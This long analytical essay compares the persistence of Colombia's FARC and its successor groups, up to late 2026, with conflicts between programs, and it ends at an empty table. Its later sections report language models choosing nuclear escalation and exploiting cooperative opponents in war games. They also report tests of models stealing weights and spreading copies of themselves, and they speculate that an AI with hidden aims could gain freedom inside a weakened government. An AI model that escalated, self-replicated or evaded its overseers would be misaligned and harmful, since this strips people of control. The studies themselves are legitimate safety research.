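Azerbaijan defeated the Karabakh government in a day partly because that government had to defend a capital and a fixed territory. The Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC) had neither to defend, and the Colombian state fought it for half a century without destroying it. FARC gave up its weapons after a 2016 peace accord, but other armed groups, some led by former FARC members, then moved into much of the land it had controlled.

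### A small army in a large country

In the decade after 1948, fighting between supporters of Colombia's Liberal and Conservative parties killed about 200,000 people. Communist peasants armed themselves and settled in remote valleys. In May 1964 the army attacked one of these settlements, Marquetalia, and a few dozen fighters escaped. One of them, Manuel Marulanda, later led FARC until his death in 2008.

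Colombia is about twice the size of France. Three ranges of the Andes run through it, and the eastern half is mostly plains and rainforest with few roads. Studies such as *Geography, Rebel Capability, and the Duration of Civil Conflict* link location and terrain to how long civil wars last. The link is easy to see in Colombia, where soldiers might need days to reach a camp that its occupants could leave in an hour.

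FARC found recruits in farming areas where the state provided few schools, roads or courts. Its commanders settled disputes and punished thieves there. For a teenager with no prospect of owning land, joining meant regular meals, a uniform and some standing. FARC also recruited thousands of children, many of them by force.

For its first two decades, FARC was too small to threaten the government. *It Takes Two* (Cunningham, Gleditsch and Salehyan, 2009) argues that weak rebels can prolong a war more than strong ones. Strong rebels tend to win concessions quickly, while weak ones in remote areas can avoid defeat but cannot force any from the government. Most of the people who governed Colombia lived in cities the war rarely reached. They could tolerate a few ambushes a year in the jungle more easily than they could pay for an army large enough to occupy it.

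### Drug money and long wars

In the early 1980s FARC began taxing coca, the plant used to make cocaine, and some of its units later traded in the drug. It also extorted money from ranchers and companies, and kidnapped thousands of people for ransom. With this income, FARC could pay its fighters without a state sponsor. *How Insurgencies End* (Connable and Libicki, RAND, 2010) studied 89 insurgencies and found that losing a sponsor was one of the clearest signs of coming defeat. In wars that were decided, insurgents with a state sponsor won two for every one they lost, while those whose sponsor withdrew completely won one for every four they lost.

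Fearon (2004), in *Why Do Some Civil Wars Last So Much Longer than Others?*, compared 128 civil wars since 1945 to find what the longest had in common. In 17 of these wars, including Colombia's, the rebels relied heavily on contraband such as cocaine, opium or diamonds. Fearon estimated that these 17 had a median length of 28 years, compared with 6 years for the rest. After he allowed for other differences between the wars, those with contraband still lasted about 2.6 times as long.

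The size of this effect is uncertain, because ten of the 17 wars were still going on and Fearon had to estimate how long they would last. He also tested the pattern on the same wars in which he found it, and acknowledges that he should have set some aside for a separate test. Long wars may also lead to drug money rather than the reverse, since Fearon suggests that any rebel group that survives long enough may eventually enter the trade. FARC had fought for more than fifteen years before it taxed coca, so drugs cannot explain its early survival, though they help explain its later growth.

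Fearon counted Colombia's war as 37 years old in 2000, but its length depends on how researchers treat quiet periods. *Sovereignty Rupture as a Central Concept in Quantitative Measures of Civil War* (Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl, 2019) shows how much the dates can vary. The first two rules below use the Uppsala/PRIO dataset, the most common source for civil war studies. The third is the paper's own and counts a war as ongoing as long as an armed challenge to the government's authority continues, with some allowance for years with few deaths.

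| Rule | Colombia's war or wars |
|---|---|
| At least 25 battle deaths in a year | 1964 until the 2010s |
| At least 1,000 battle deaths in a year | Ten years between 1985 and 2005, in six separate spells |
| A continuing armed challenge to the government | 1948–1966 and 1978–2015 |

If Fearon had dated the start of the war to 1978, it would have lasted 22 years by 2000, still far longer than most. His finding does not depend on this one case. But when Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl reran several other published studies with their own dates for civil wars, many of the results weakened or disappeared.

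### Growth and retreat

FARC agreed to a ceasefire in 1984 and helped found a legal party, the Patriotic Union, the following year. Paramilitary groups, drug traffickers and members of the security forces then murdered thousands of the party's members, including two presidential candidates. FARC had kept its army, and many of its commanders concluded that they would have been killed without it.

By the late 1990s FARC had more than 15,000 fighters. They overran several army bases and took hundreds of soldiers and police prisoner. In 1998 President Andrés Pastrana withdrew troops from an area the size of Switzerland to hold peace talks there. FARC used the area to train fighters and hold hostages, and the talks collapsed in February 2002.

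FARC's success helped to turn the war against it. Connable and Libicki note that an insurgency's military strength can backfire by alarming the government into a greater effort, and they mention FARC as one that faced a revived government campaign. Kidnappings on main roads had brought the war to city dwellers, who elected Álvaro Uribe president in 2002 on a promise to defeat FARC. He taxed the wealthy to pay for a larger army. The United States had been supplying helicopters, training and intelligence since 2000 under Plan Colombia. By 2010 FARC had lost roughly half its fighters and retreated from the areas around the main cities.

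Pressure of this kind can shrink an insurgency without ending it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an organization recruits 3,000 people a year and loses 15 percent of its members to death, capture and desertion. Its size will settle at 3,000 ÷ 0.15 = 20,000. If the army doubles the loss rate to 30 percent, the organization will shrink until it levels off at about 10,000. To eliminate it, the government must also cut off its recruits or destroy the command that organizes them.

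### Killing the commanders

On 1 March 2008 Colombian aircraft bombed a camp just inside Ecuador and killed Raúl Reyes, one of the seven members of FARC's ruling secretariat. Within days a bodyguard murdered another member, Iván Ríos, and Marulanda died of natural causes later that month. An air raid killed Jorge Briceño, FARC's main field commander, in September 2010, and soldiers killed Alfonso Cano, Marulanda's successor, in November 2011. FARC named Rodrigo Londoño as its new leader less than two weeks later and continued to operate.

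Researchers disagree about how often such killings work. Jenna Jordan's *When Heads Roll* (2009) examined 298 cases since 1945 in which governments targeted a group's leaders, according to University of Chicago Magazine's *Rethinking the rolling heads*. The Wilson Quarterly (2010) reports that in Jordan's study, 70 percent of the groups that kept their leaders collapsed, a higher rate than among those that lost them. But governments have little time to find the leader of a group that falls apart in its first year, so the groups that lost leaders would tend to be more durable to begin with.

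Johnston, in *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012), dealt with this problem by comparing successful attempts to kill or capture leaders with failed ones. Luck often decides whether an attempt succeeds. In 1916, for example, an American team poisoned the coffee of Pancho Villa, a Mexican rebel leader, who drank half of it and became only slightly ill. In 90 campaigns against insurgents between 1975 and 2003, Johnston found 118 attempts, 46 of them successful. In years when an attempt succeeded, the campaign was 27 percentage points more likely to end than in years when attempts failed, and the government was 32 points more likely to win.

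Johnston found that the successes and failures mostly happened in similar conflicts, although the successes tended to be in more populous countries. Something he couldn't measure might still have affected the results. For instance, a government with good informers is probably better both at finding a leader and at winning the war.

Price, in *Targeting Top Terrorists* (2012), studied 207 terrorist groups active between 1970 and 2008 and 204 cases in which they lost a leader to death or capture. He counted a group as dead after two years without a violent attack. Jordan (2012), reviewing the study in *Article Review 15*, reports his main result, that groups that lost a leader were 3.6 to 6.7 times as likely to end as groups that did not. She adds that only about 30 percent of the groups that lost a leader ended within two years.

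Those two figures are compatible. If a group normally has a 3 percent chance of ending in any year, and losing its leader multiplies that chance by five, the chance rises to 15 percent. At that rate, 72 percent of such groups will still be active after two years. Killing leaders can therefore make groups much more likely to end and still leave most of them active. Much of the disagreement comes from what each study compares and how soon a result must appear to count. The samples also differ, because Johnston included insurgents who did not attack civilians.

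The studies also disagree about how a group's age changes the effect of removing its leader. Johnston found that the effect may be larger in campaigns more than ten years old, while Price and Jordan found little effect on groups older than twenty. Jordan suspects that Johnston would have found the same if he had divided the older campaigns more finely. By 2011 FARC was 47 years old. Price also argues that organizations that exist to make money replace their leaders more easily than those held together by a leader's ideas. FARC, which had a large income, was a mixture of the two.

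None of these studies is much evidence about what happened to FARC, because all their data end before Cano's death. Johnston and Price also count only top leaders, so they would leave out Reyes and Briceño. The killings did not break up the organization, but they showed the remaining commanders that they were no longer safe in their own camps. Fighters still obeyed the leaders who remained, which the government needed if it was going to negotiate.

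### Why the accord became possible

Juan Manuel Santos, Uribe's former defence minister, became president in 2010 and soon made secret contact with FARC. Formal talks began in 2012 and moved to Havana. William Zartman, an American political scientist, had argued since the 1980s that enemies negotiate seriously once they are in a "mutually hurting stalemate". In such a stalemate, both sides are suffering, neither expects to win by fighting harder, and both see a possible way out through talks.

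By 2012 FARC had little hope of taking power by force. The government had spent ten years on its largest offensive and still faced thousands of fighters in places it could not hold. But the war was hurting the government less than it was hurting FARC. Colombia's economy was growing quickly, and the fighting had moved away from the cities again. Santos could have kept fighting for years, so his own view of the war probably mattered as much to his decision to negotiate as the stalemate did.

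Critics object that people can recognize such a stalemate only afterwards. Neither side could win in 2000 either, and the war was deadlier then, yet those talks failed. Zartman answers that the stalemate depends on what leaders believe, and that it makes an agreement possible without guaranteeing one. In 2000 FARC was still growing and the government was expecting American helicopters, so both had reason to think they would do better by waiting. This explains the difference well, but it would have been hard to use as a forecast, because outsiders seldom know what leaders believe until they start talking. Similarly, Connable and Libicki write that an insurgency can be effectively over for several years before either side realizes who has won.

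Fearon asks why so many stalemated wars go on for decades if a stalemate gives both sides a reason to settle. He attributes this to a commitment problem, in which the rebels expect the government to break its promises once it recovers its strength. Two states that make peace can both keep their armies, but rebels usually have to disband. *Civil War Termination* (2013) points out that the government can then take back what it conceded. FARC had seen this happen to the Patriotic Union even though FARC itself had not disarmed.

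Fearon's model deals with rebels who want to govern their own region, which FARC did not, but it suggests another reason the later talks went better. In 2000 the government was weak and about to become stronger, so FARC had reason to doubt that any generous offer would last. By 2012 the government had already recovered. Its terms were less generous, but it was also less likely to regret them.

The accord tried to reduce the remaining risk. FARC handed its weapons to a United Nations mission instead of the Colombian army. FARC also received ten guaranteed seats in Congress for two terms, and members who confessed to serious crimes could avoid prison. In October 2016 voters rejected the accord by less than half a percentage point, partly because they thought these terms too lenient. The two sides revised it, and Congress approved the new version in November.

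### Those who stayed out

About 13,000 FARC members disarmed, according to Ferré-Sadurní and Rios's *Un recorrido por el interminable conflicto armado en Colombia*. The figure includes prisoners and part-time militia. FARC's former leaders now run a small legal party. They no longer have an army, but unlike Karabakh's government, they can still compete for power.

Some FARC units never disarmed, including part of the First Front, which refused even before the accord was signed. In 2019 Iván Márquez, who had led FARC's negotiators in Havana, took up arms again and accused the state of betraying the agreement. He had some grounds for this, since assassins have killed more than 400 former FARC members since 2016. But the splinter groups also had a reason to stay armed in the coca fields, illegal gold mines and smuggling routes that FARC had given up and the state was slow to take over.

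Ferré-Sadurní and Rios report that Colombia's illegal armed groups now have about 27,000 members, compared with 18,000 before the accord. They operate in 47 percent of municipalities, up from 18 percent in 2019. These counts are rough and don't measure how well the groups fight. None of the groups has FARC's old ambition of marching on Bogotá, and they have used most of their growth to control territory and the income from it.

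Connable and Libicki observe that beaten insurgencies can split into smaller, more violent organizations. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl add that a split may indicate that the government is winning, because military pressure breaks groups apart. In Colombia, however, several splinters formed in response to a peace agreement, and they multiplied where the government applied too little pressure.

The National Liberation Army (ELN), a separate guerrilla group also founded in 1964, was never part of the accord. Santos had begun talks with FARC alone, which made an agreement easier to reach. Cunningham (2006), in *Veto Players and Civil War Duration*, argues that wars last longer when more parties must approve a settlement, partly because fewer possible deals will satisfy them all. For instance, if each party would accept 60 percent of possible deals and their preferences are unrelated, two parties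 would both accept 36 percent of the deals, but four would all accept only about 13 percent. Each party also has a reason to hold out until the others have made concessions. Cunningham (2012), in *The effects of veto players on conflict severity*, reports that a war with four such parties is nearly four times as likely to last thirteen years as a war with two.

The 2016 accord left out the ELN, which remained able to fight. Gustavo Petro, who became president in 2022, instead sought truces with many groups at once under a policy called "total peace". His critics say the groups used the truces to expand. Petro blames their growth on the previous government's failure to carry out the 2016 accord. Both may be right, since the groups were growing before he took office and continued to grow under him.

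### Catatumbo

The worst fighting since the accord has been in Catatumbo, a coca-growing region on the Venezuelan border. In January 2025 the ELN tried to drive out the 33rd Front, a group of former FARC units and new recruits. A year later, El País' *La guerra del Catatumbo se recrudece* (2026) reported that more than 85,000 people had fled. Human Rights Watch's *Armed Groups' Abuses Continue in Border Areas* (2026) put the number above 100,000.

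The ELN failed to eliminate its rival. A shopkeeper told El País that he had gone home in June 2025 and fled again after the 33rd Front counterattacked in December. The 33rd Front was then in peace talks with the government, but those talks did not cover its war with the ELN. In October 2026 a regional peace adviser told Caracol Radio that the two groups had been fighting for 21 months (*Más de 10 presuntos guerrilleros habrían muerto en combates en Tibú*, 2026). The ELN faced some of the obstacles the army had faced against FARC, including difficult terrain and an opponent with its own income and recruits.

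The border has long given the ELN a refuge, and Connable and Libicki found that insurgents rarely survive without one. The American military intervention in Venezuela in January 2026 could eventually make that refuge less safe, but fighting in Catatumbo continued afterward. Petro's government bombed the ELN there in February 2026, killing seven of its members, and again in April, according to Infobae's *Intensos combates y bombardeos mantienen bajo presión a la comunidad* (2026). These were its only two bombings of the ELN in nearly four years, compared with twelve of the largest FARC splinter group.

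Abelardo de la Espriella became president in August 2026 and promised a harder line. By mid-November his government had carried out three air strikes in Catatumbo, killing ten people, and had arrested six more in the ground operations that followed. Residents told Human Rights Watch that this had done little to weaken the armed groups' control. On 8 November members of the 33rd Front ordered people in one village to leave or risk being killed as ELN collaborators. Drones carrying explosives killed at least five people in the region in the first half of November.

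Attacks have also increased elsewhere. El Nuevo Día's *Un soldado muerto y cinco presuntos disidentes abatidos en dos hechos distintos* (2026) reports that a bomb at an army base in the northern department of Cesar killed a soldier and wounded twelve on 21 November. The next day the army killed five suspected ELN members in the south-west. The opposition blames the new offensive for the wave of bombings. FARC also responded to Uribe's offensive with bombs, including one at a Bogotá social club in 2003 that killed 36 people, but it still lost ground in the following years. After four months of fighting, it is too early to tell whether De la Espriella's offensive will have a similar effect.

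## Conflicts between programs: botnets, Wikipedia bots and language models

The armed groups in Catatumbo replace the fighters they lose with recruits from the same region. Lost programs can be replaced much faster, because anyone with the code can copy it. Researchers have studied programs that compete for the same machines, programs that undo each other's edits on Wikipedia, and language models that play hostile governments in simulated crises. In all these cases the opponents are software, as rival AI systems would be, but it is unclear whether they behave like long-term rivals.

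### Botnets that compete for the same devices

A botnet is a network of devices that an outsider has infected with a program and controls remotely, usually without the owners noticing. The Mirai botnet, which appeared in August 2016, infected internet-connected cameras, video recorders, routers and printers, many of which still had their factory passwords. Its operators used these devices to flood websites and internet companies with so much traffic that the sites and services stopped working.

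*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April et al., 2017) tracks the botnet over seven months. The researchers monitored traffic to 4.7 million internet addresses and recognized Mirai by a quirk in how it searched for new devices to infect. It infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and settled at 200,000 to 300,000, with a peak of about 600,000.

Even counting the infected devices was difficult. Mirai's searches came from 55.4 million addresses, more than ninety times the peak number of infected devices, partly because internet providers keep giving the same device new addresses. Antonakakis and his colleagues therefore counted only the devices searching at the start of each hour. Anyone trying to remove every copy of a program from the internet would face the same difficulty.

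When Mirai took over a device, it shut down any competing infection it found there, including other versions of Mirai. But if the owner unplugged an infected camera and plugged it back in, Mirai was gone and the weak password remained, so the next botnet to find the camera could take it. No botnet could hold a device permanently unless it could survive restarts.

Hajime, another large botnet, came to prominence in the same autumn. Herwig, Harvey and colleagues reported in 2019 that it targeted many of the same devices as Mirai but controlled them very differently. Mirai's devices took orders from central servers, while Hajime's passed information to each other over a public peer-to-peer network, so a rival or a police force had no central server to seize. Hajime also closed some of the entry points that Mirai used, and security researchers did not see it attack anyone.

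Mirai's control servers were a weakness, but by late 2016 Mirai no longer had a single owner, because someone had published its code that September and other people soon ran their own versions. Antonakakis and colleagues found 33 separate clusters of control servers. In February 2017, police arrested a suspect in one large attack, but this did not stop the other operators. Botnets built on Mirai's code were still launching record-sized attacks in 2025.

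Restarts explain why neither botnet could keep a particular device, but not why both survived. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every device restarts once a month, and that each botnet's chance of taking a restarted device depends on how many devices it has searching and how fast they search. If each botnet starts with half the devices but one searches 10 percent faster, the ratio of their sizes grows by 10 percent a month. After four years it is 1.1⁴⁸, or about 97 to 1, and the slower botnet has almost disappeared.

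A small advantage could therefore drive a rival out of nearly all the devices that both can infect. The weaker botnet can survive on devices that only it can infect, and its operator can look for more of them. Later versions of Mirai added new types of device. Even if a botnet is deleted from every device, an operator who still has the code can start again from a single machine. The Taliban's leaders were similarly free to return after they lost Kabul.

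It is unclear how often Mirai and Hajime took devices from each other. *Analyzing the Propagation of IoT Botnets* notes that researchers have found it difficult to measure the growth of either botnet and have mostly relied on decoy devices set up to attract infections. Because a decoy records only attempts to infect it, it cannot show which botnet controlled another device at a given time.

The contest also lacked the restraint of most long rivalries. State cyber operations against rivals have mostly stayed limited, but Mirai removed competing infections whenever it found them. The conflict stayed small because each program could do little to the other. Neither could threaten the other or offer it a deal, and people made the important decisions, such as which devices to target next.

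### Wikipedia bots that undid each other's edits

Bots on Wikipedia are programs that make routine edits, such as correcting links or removing vandalism. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016) examined every edit in 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010 for reverts, in which one editor undoes another's change by restoring an earlier version of the page. On English Wikipedia, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times over the ten years, compared with an average of 3 times for humans. The average for bots ranged from 24 on German Wikipedia to 185 on Portuguese Wikipedia.

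Tsvetkova and her colleagues point out that bots edit far more than people and that a smaller share of bots' edits were reverts, so these averages do not show that bots were more prone to conflict. The difference between German and Portuguese bots disappeared once the researchers accounted for how much each group edited.

Bots typically reverted each other about a month apart, because they work through articles in turn, while people often responded within minutes or a day. Some pairs of bots kept reverting each other for years, while people were more likely to have quick, one-sided disputes. Among pairs on English Wikipedia with more than five reverts, 52 percent of bot pairs reverted each other fairly evenly, compared with 42 percent of human pairs.

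Geiger and Halfaker repeated the study with a larger dataset in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (2017) and concluded that most of these reverts were not fights. One of their examples is a page called "Japan-United States relations", which only redirected readers to the main article. In February 2009 a human editor added spaces around the dash in the main article's title, and a bot called Xqbot updated the redirect to point to the new title. Later that year another person removed the spaces, and a second bot, DarknessBot, changed the redirect back. Both bots were running the same code to do the same job, but in the edit record one appears to undo the other's work.

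Geiger and Halfaker found 561,936 reverts between bots in the articles of seven Wikipedia language editions from 2001 to 2016. In 93.9 percent of them, the reverted bot never responded. About 96 percent came from work on page redirects or on links between language editions. They classified the reverts using the short descriptions that bots leave with their edits, and checked samples against the edits themselves. They estimate that at most 4 percent were real conflicts, and probably only about 0.5 percent.

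The studies may disagree partly because they cover different years. In March 2013 one bot, with the community's approval, removed 146,614 contributions by other bots in 20 days, because a new central database had made the old links unnecessary. The clean-up that year added many harmless reverts to Geiger and Halfaker's data but none to the earlier study's data. Real conflicts could therefore have made up more than 0.5 percent of reverts between bots before 2011.

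But Geiger and Halfaker's main objection still stands. Tsvetkova and colleagues also found that most of the apparent disagreement involved bots that maintained links between languages, which Geiger and Halfaker consider routine work. Tsvetkova and colleagues believed that this disagreement had ended when the new database took over those links. Geiger and Halfaker had both worked for the foundation that runs Wikipedia, so they knew the site well but may also have had some reason to defend it. They published their data and code, so others can check their classification.

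A few of the fights were real. Mathbot, which maintained lists of mathematical topics, wrote some links in a longer form than necessary. FrescoBot shortened them every month or two, and Mathbot restored the longer form at its next daily update. The two reverted each other 41 times between April 2010 and October 2012. Then somebody noticed, and a developer fixed the problem. In July 2016 a bug in another bot led to 41 reverts on one page in four days, and 396 across 15 pages. The bot's developer fixed the bug soon after hearing about it.

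Mathbot was also involved in a harder dispute. Its lists linked to pages that Wikipedia's rules discouraged editors from linking to directly, so other bots corrected the links and Mathbot put them back. The bots could have continued this indefinitely. This time the people involved disagreed about what the lists were for, and they argued for two months and 17,500 words before agreeing that Mathbot would follow the rules in the public lists and keep separate lists for the mathematicians.

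None of these exchanges was a bounded conflict, because the bots could do nothing worse to each other than undo edits, which took almost no effort. An administrator could have blocked either bot at any time, whereas India and Pakistan have no such authority above them. The fights lasted because nobody was paying attention, so they show how long programs can work against each other when their makers have no reason to want it.

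### Language models playing rival governments

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can respond to threats and offers in ways that simple bots cannot. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test with models that are now obsolete. In each simulation, copies of one model governed eight fictional countries for fourteen turns. All five models tended to escalate, and in rare cases a country used nuclear weapons.

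Later experiments used newer models and compared them more closely with each other. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of two nuclear-armed countries in 21 games. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. One country had more nuclear weapons and the other had a larger army. The seven scenarios included a test of an alliance, a race for minerals and the fear of a surprise nuclear attack.

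Each turn, both models predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then simultaneously chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. The side that acted more aggressively generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game outright. Otherwise, the winner was the side that was ahead after 40 turns, or at an earlier deadline in some scenarios.

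Payne also built in accidents. An action at or above the level of nuclear signalling had a 5 to 15 percent chance of becoming more severe than the model chose. Only the side that had the accident was told it was an accident.

By Payne's count, models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games and threatened strategic attack, which would destroy cities, in 76 percent. The table gives the share of games in which each model reached each level of escalation, and its wins against the other two.

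| Model | Tactical strike or higher | Strategic threat or higher | All-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

These figures probably overstate how often the models fired nuclear weapons. Payne counts every action ranked at or above a tactical strike, and two of the higher-ranked actions are threats. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less severe action, which an accident then escalated to all-out war.

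After a nuclear threat or attack, the other side reduced its level of force only about a quarter of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The most conciliatory choice they made was to return to the starting positions, which they did 45 times, or in 6.9 percent of their moves.

Payne suggests that training may have made concessions hard for the models to choose, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The design of the games is a simpler explanation. A side that backed down while its opponent pressed on would lose territory, and in the alliance scenario each model was also told that appearing weak would make its allies defect. A human player with the same instructions might have refused to concede too. A 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues is better evidence of a difference between models and people. Payne reports that models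 in that study were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

Different models behaved differently in the same scenario, so the instructions don't fully explain their behavior. In the test of an alliance, Claude and Gemini reached strategic nuclear threats in a game that lasted 16 turns. When GPT-5.2 played against itself in that scenario, the game lasted all 40 turns and neither side went beyond announcing that it might consider nuclear weapons, which was the closest the tournament came to a bounded conflict.

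The game is weak evidence that two AI systems could keep a conflict limited for long. One side lost territory slowly throughout, so it might have lost outright if the game had continued. The two players were copies of the same model. They also never had to recover from a serious accident, because any accident would have pushed one of them past the level at which both stopped.

### How victory and deadlines change the game

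GPT-5.2 was far more aggressive in games with a deadline. Its typical peak level of escalation rose from moving nuclear weapons forward to between a strategic threat and a final warning. It lost every game against other models without a deadline but won six of eight with one. In one game it held back for most of 18 turns, then launched an attack that an accident turned into all-out war. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed.

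A known ending would make restraint less attractive to almost any player. Suppose two rivals each gain 3 points a turn while both hold back. An all-out attack gives the attacker 5 points that turn, and if the victim survives, they fight from then on for 1 point a turn each. If there is always a 90 percent chance of another turn, a game lasts ten turns on average. Holding back is then worth 3 × 10 = 30 points, while attacking is worth 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14. On a turn that both know is the last, attacking is worth 5 points and holding back 3. If both expect an attack on the last turn, they also have less reason to hold back on the turn before.

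Even without a deadline, the possibility of eliminating the opponent can have the same effect. Suppose a successful attack removes the victim and leaves the attacker with 4 points a turn. Success is worth 5 + 0.9 × 40 = 41 points and failure is still worth 14, so attacking is better if its chance of success is above about 59 percent. Payne's games offered this kind of victory, and 18 or 19 of the 21 ended with one (he gives both figures). In games without a deadline, Claude beat other models every time by escalating, and its defeated opponents could not retaliate.

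The scoring also gave the players little reason to bargain. Fearon's bargaining range exists only because war is destructive, but in Payne's games one side's gain in territory was exactly the other's loss. Destruction weakened the armed forces but did not lower the winner's score, except that the game ended at once if both sides chose all-out war at the same time. Rivals in the Aegean, by contrast, both lose if a war stops trade and tourism, whoever ends up with the islets.

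Forty turns are also too few to show how a rivalry develops over decades. Each model received only its opponent's last five moves and a fading record of major deceptions. No government changed, no defeated army rebuilt, and no patron lost interest. The risk of an accident also accumulates over time. At 5 percent per turn, a side that kept signalling nuclear threats for 40 turns would have an 87 percent chance of at least one accident. Long-term rivals therefore need to recover from accidents as well as try to prevent them, but a game that ends soon after the first serious accident cannot test recovery.

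An experiment closer to the Korean or Aegean cases would have no knockout victory and no announced last turn. It would let a beaten side recover and penalize both sides for the damage they did. It would also have to run long enough for one model to replace another partway through, since developers have already replaced all three models that Payne tested.

Repeated games in which neither player can eliminate the other during a match are closer to enduring rivalries in one respect. Payne describes an earlier tournament that he ran with Baptiste Alloui-Cros, in which models made nearly 32,000 decisions in the prisoner's dilemma, a game where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this badly hurt their scores. But the tournament was evolutionary. Players that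 scored well multiplied from one round to the next and those that scored badly could die out, so a player could still eliminate its opponents eventually by beating them often enough.

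## Which conditions would hold between rival AI systems

In Payne's simulations, a model could eliminate its opponent because the rules allowed it. People disagree about whether a real AI system could do the same. In *The polarity problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether one superintelligence will shape the future or several will. If only one does, a long rivalry between AI systems could not form, and we could learn little from the human cases about how such systems would treat each other.

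### Whether one system would dominate

The argument for dominance usually starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best people at every kind of intellectual work. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players, such as states, racing to deploy it. The player that deploys first, the leader, pays a cost I. With probability π the AGI works as intended and is worth V, of which the other player, the follower, gets a share S. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each player D. Their expected payoffs are

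leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it does not affect which player does better. If S is below one half, leading beats following whenever V is above I ÷ [(1 − 2S)π]. But the leader expects to gain from deploying only if V is above [I + (1 − π)D] ÷ [(1 − S)π]. Tan calls the range of V between these two values the "suicide region", because each player races to deploy something it expects will leave it worse off.

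Suppose, using invented numbers, that I is 10, D is 400, π is 80 percent, and the follower gains nothing. Leading is then better than following when V is above 12.5, but deploying brings an expected gain only when V is above 112.5. If V is 50, the leader expects to lose 50 and the follower 80, so both race. Doubling D raises the upper threshold to 212.5 and leaves the lower one unchanged.

Tan assumes that the follower's share is close to zero, because AGI would let the leader dominate the follower in every field and leave it no way to retaliate. He contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a first strike becomes less attractive as the expected damage from retaliation grows. Because the model assumes dominance, it can't show that one system would dominate, but it does show how much the need to rush depends on that assumption. If the follower in the example kept more than 37.5 percent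 of the value, both players would rather follow than lead when V is 50, and neither would need to rush.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question whether the first AGI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a large enough lead to take over the world. They picture AI progress as a series of capability levels, where a system at level 30 might be able to overwhelm one at level 15 but not one at level 29. If so, the owner would need a long lead, and its competitors have several ways to shorten it.

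A developer that has fallen behind can copy the leader by training its own model on the leader's outputs, or by stealing the leader's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report a common view that AI companies reach only level two or three on a five-level security scale, where the top level would stop the best-equipped states. A state that expected to be dominated could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

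A developer's lead matters more the faster AI improves. If capability doubles every four months, a developer six months ahead has a system about 2.8 times as capable as its competitor's. If AI systems took over AI research and cut the doubling time to one month, the same six-month lead would make the developer's system 64 times as capable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that software gains might build on each other in this way, and they treat how soon they would run out as a major uncertainty.

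Even a large technical lead might not bring a quick military victory, because factories still have to build the weapons. Some analysts fear that AI could find and destroy a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). Fearon argues that countermeasures could stop even a superintelligence from doing this.

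All of this is argument, since nobody has built a system that could test it. Several rivals seem more likely to last if progress is gradual and the leader's methods leak. A sudden acceleration inside one well-guarded laboratory would favour a single winner.

### Rival systems or rival states

Most of this debate is about states that use AI, particularly the United States and China. The governments are the rivals, and the AI they own is a weapon, an adviser or a source of wealth. If both governments replaced their models, they would still have the same quarrel. The record of human rivalries applies fairly directly to them because they have territory, voters and armies.

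AI systems would themselves be rivals only if they pursued incompatible goals, perhaps ones their owners had not intended. Replacing one of the models might then end the rivalry. In practice the two kinds of rivalry could overlap. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, suggest that a government worn down by a long war might hand intelligence and coordination work to AI systems to replace officials it has lost. A system with hidden aims would then have more information and more freedom to pursue them. Kempkey and her colleagues call this the most speculative part of their analysis.

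### Whether AI systems can be eliminated now

A company that runs a model only on its own servers can switch it off, but this doesn't eliminate the model, since the company can keep the weights and start it again. To eliminate it, the company would have to delete every copy and be sure that nobody had stolen one. A rival AI system could switch the model off or delete it only by breaking into the servers or persuading the people who run them.

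Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public. In early 2023 Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model, and within about two weeks someone had posted the weights publicly online. Many companies have since published weights deliberately. But a model cannot compete with a rival until somebody runs it, and its weights contain only what it learned in training, not the accounts, tools and notes that a particular copy may have been using.

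An AI system would be much harder to eliminate if it could spread without human help. In 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute tested five models on the steps this would take, such as obtaining money and computing power, taking model weights from a server, and starting a copy elsewhere. On 15 of the 20 kinds of task, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The models could rent machines and write programs that spread themselves, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to keep a copy running for long.

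The Institute concluded that these models posed no credible threat of replicating themselves, although they were improving quickly. It tested the steps separately in simplified environments, whereas a real attempt would have to complete all the steps in a row while people tried to stop it. A system with an 80 percent chance of success at each of five steps would complete all five only about a third of the time. But developers have since released much more capable models, and this conclusion may not apply to them.

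### Eight conditions compared

A condition carries over if it would affect rival AI systems in much the same way as it affects human opponents, and reverses if it would have the opposite effect. The last column separates what people have observed from what they have only argued.

| Condition | In human rivalries | Between rival AI systems | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
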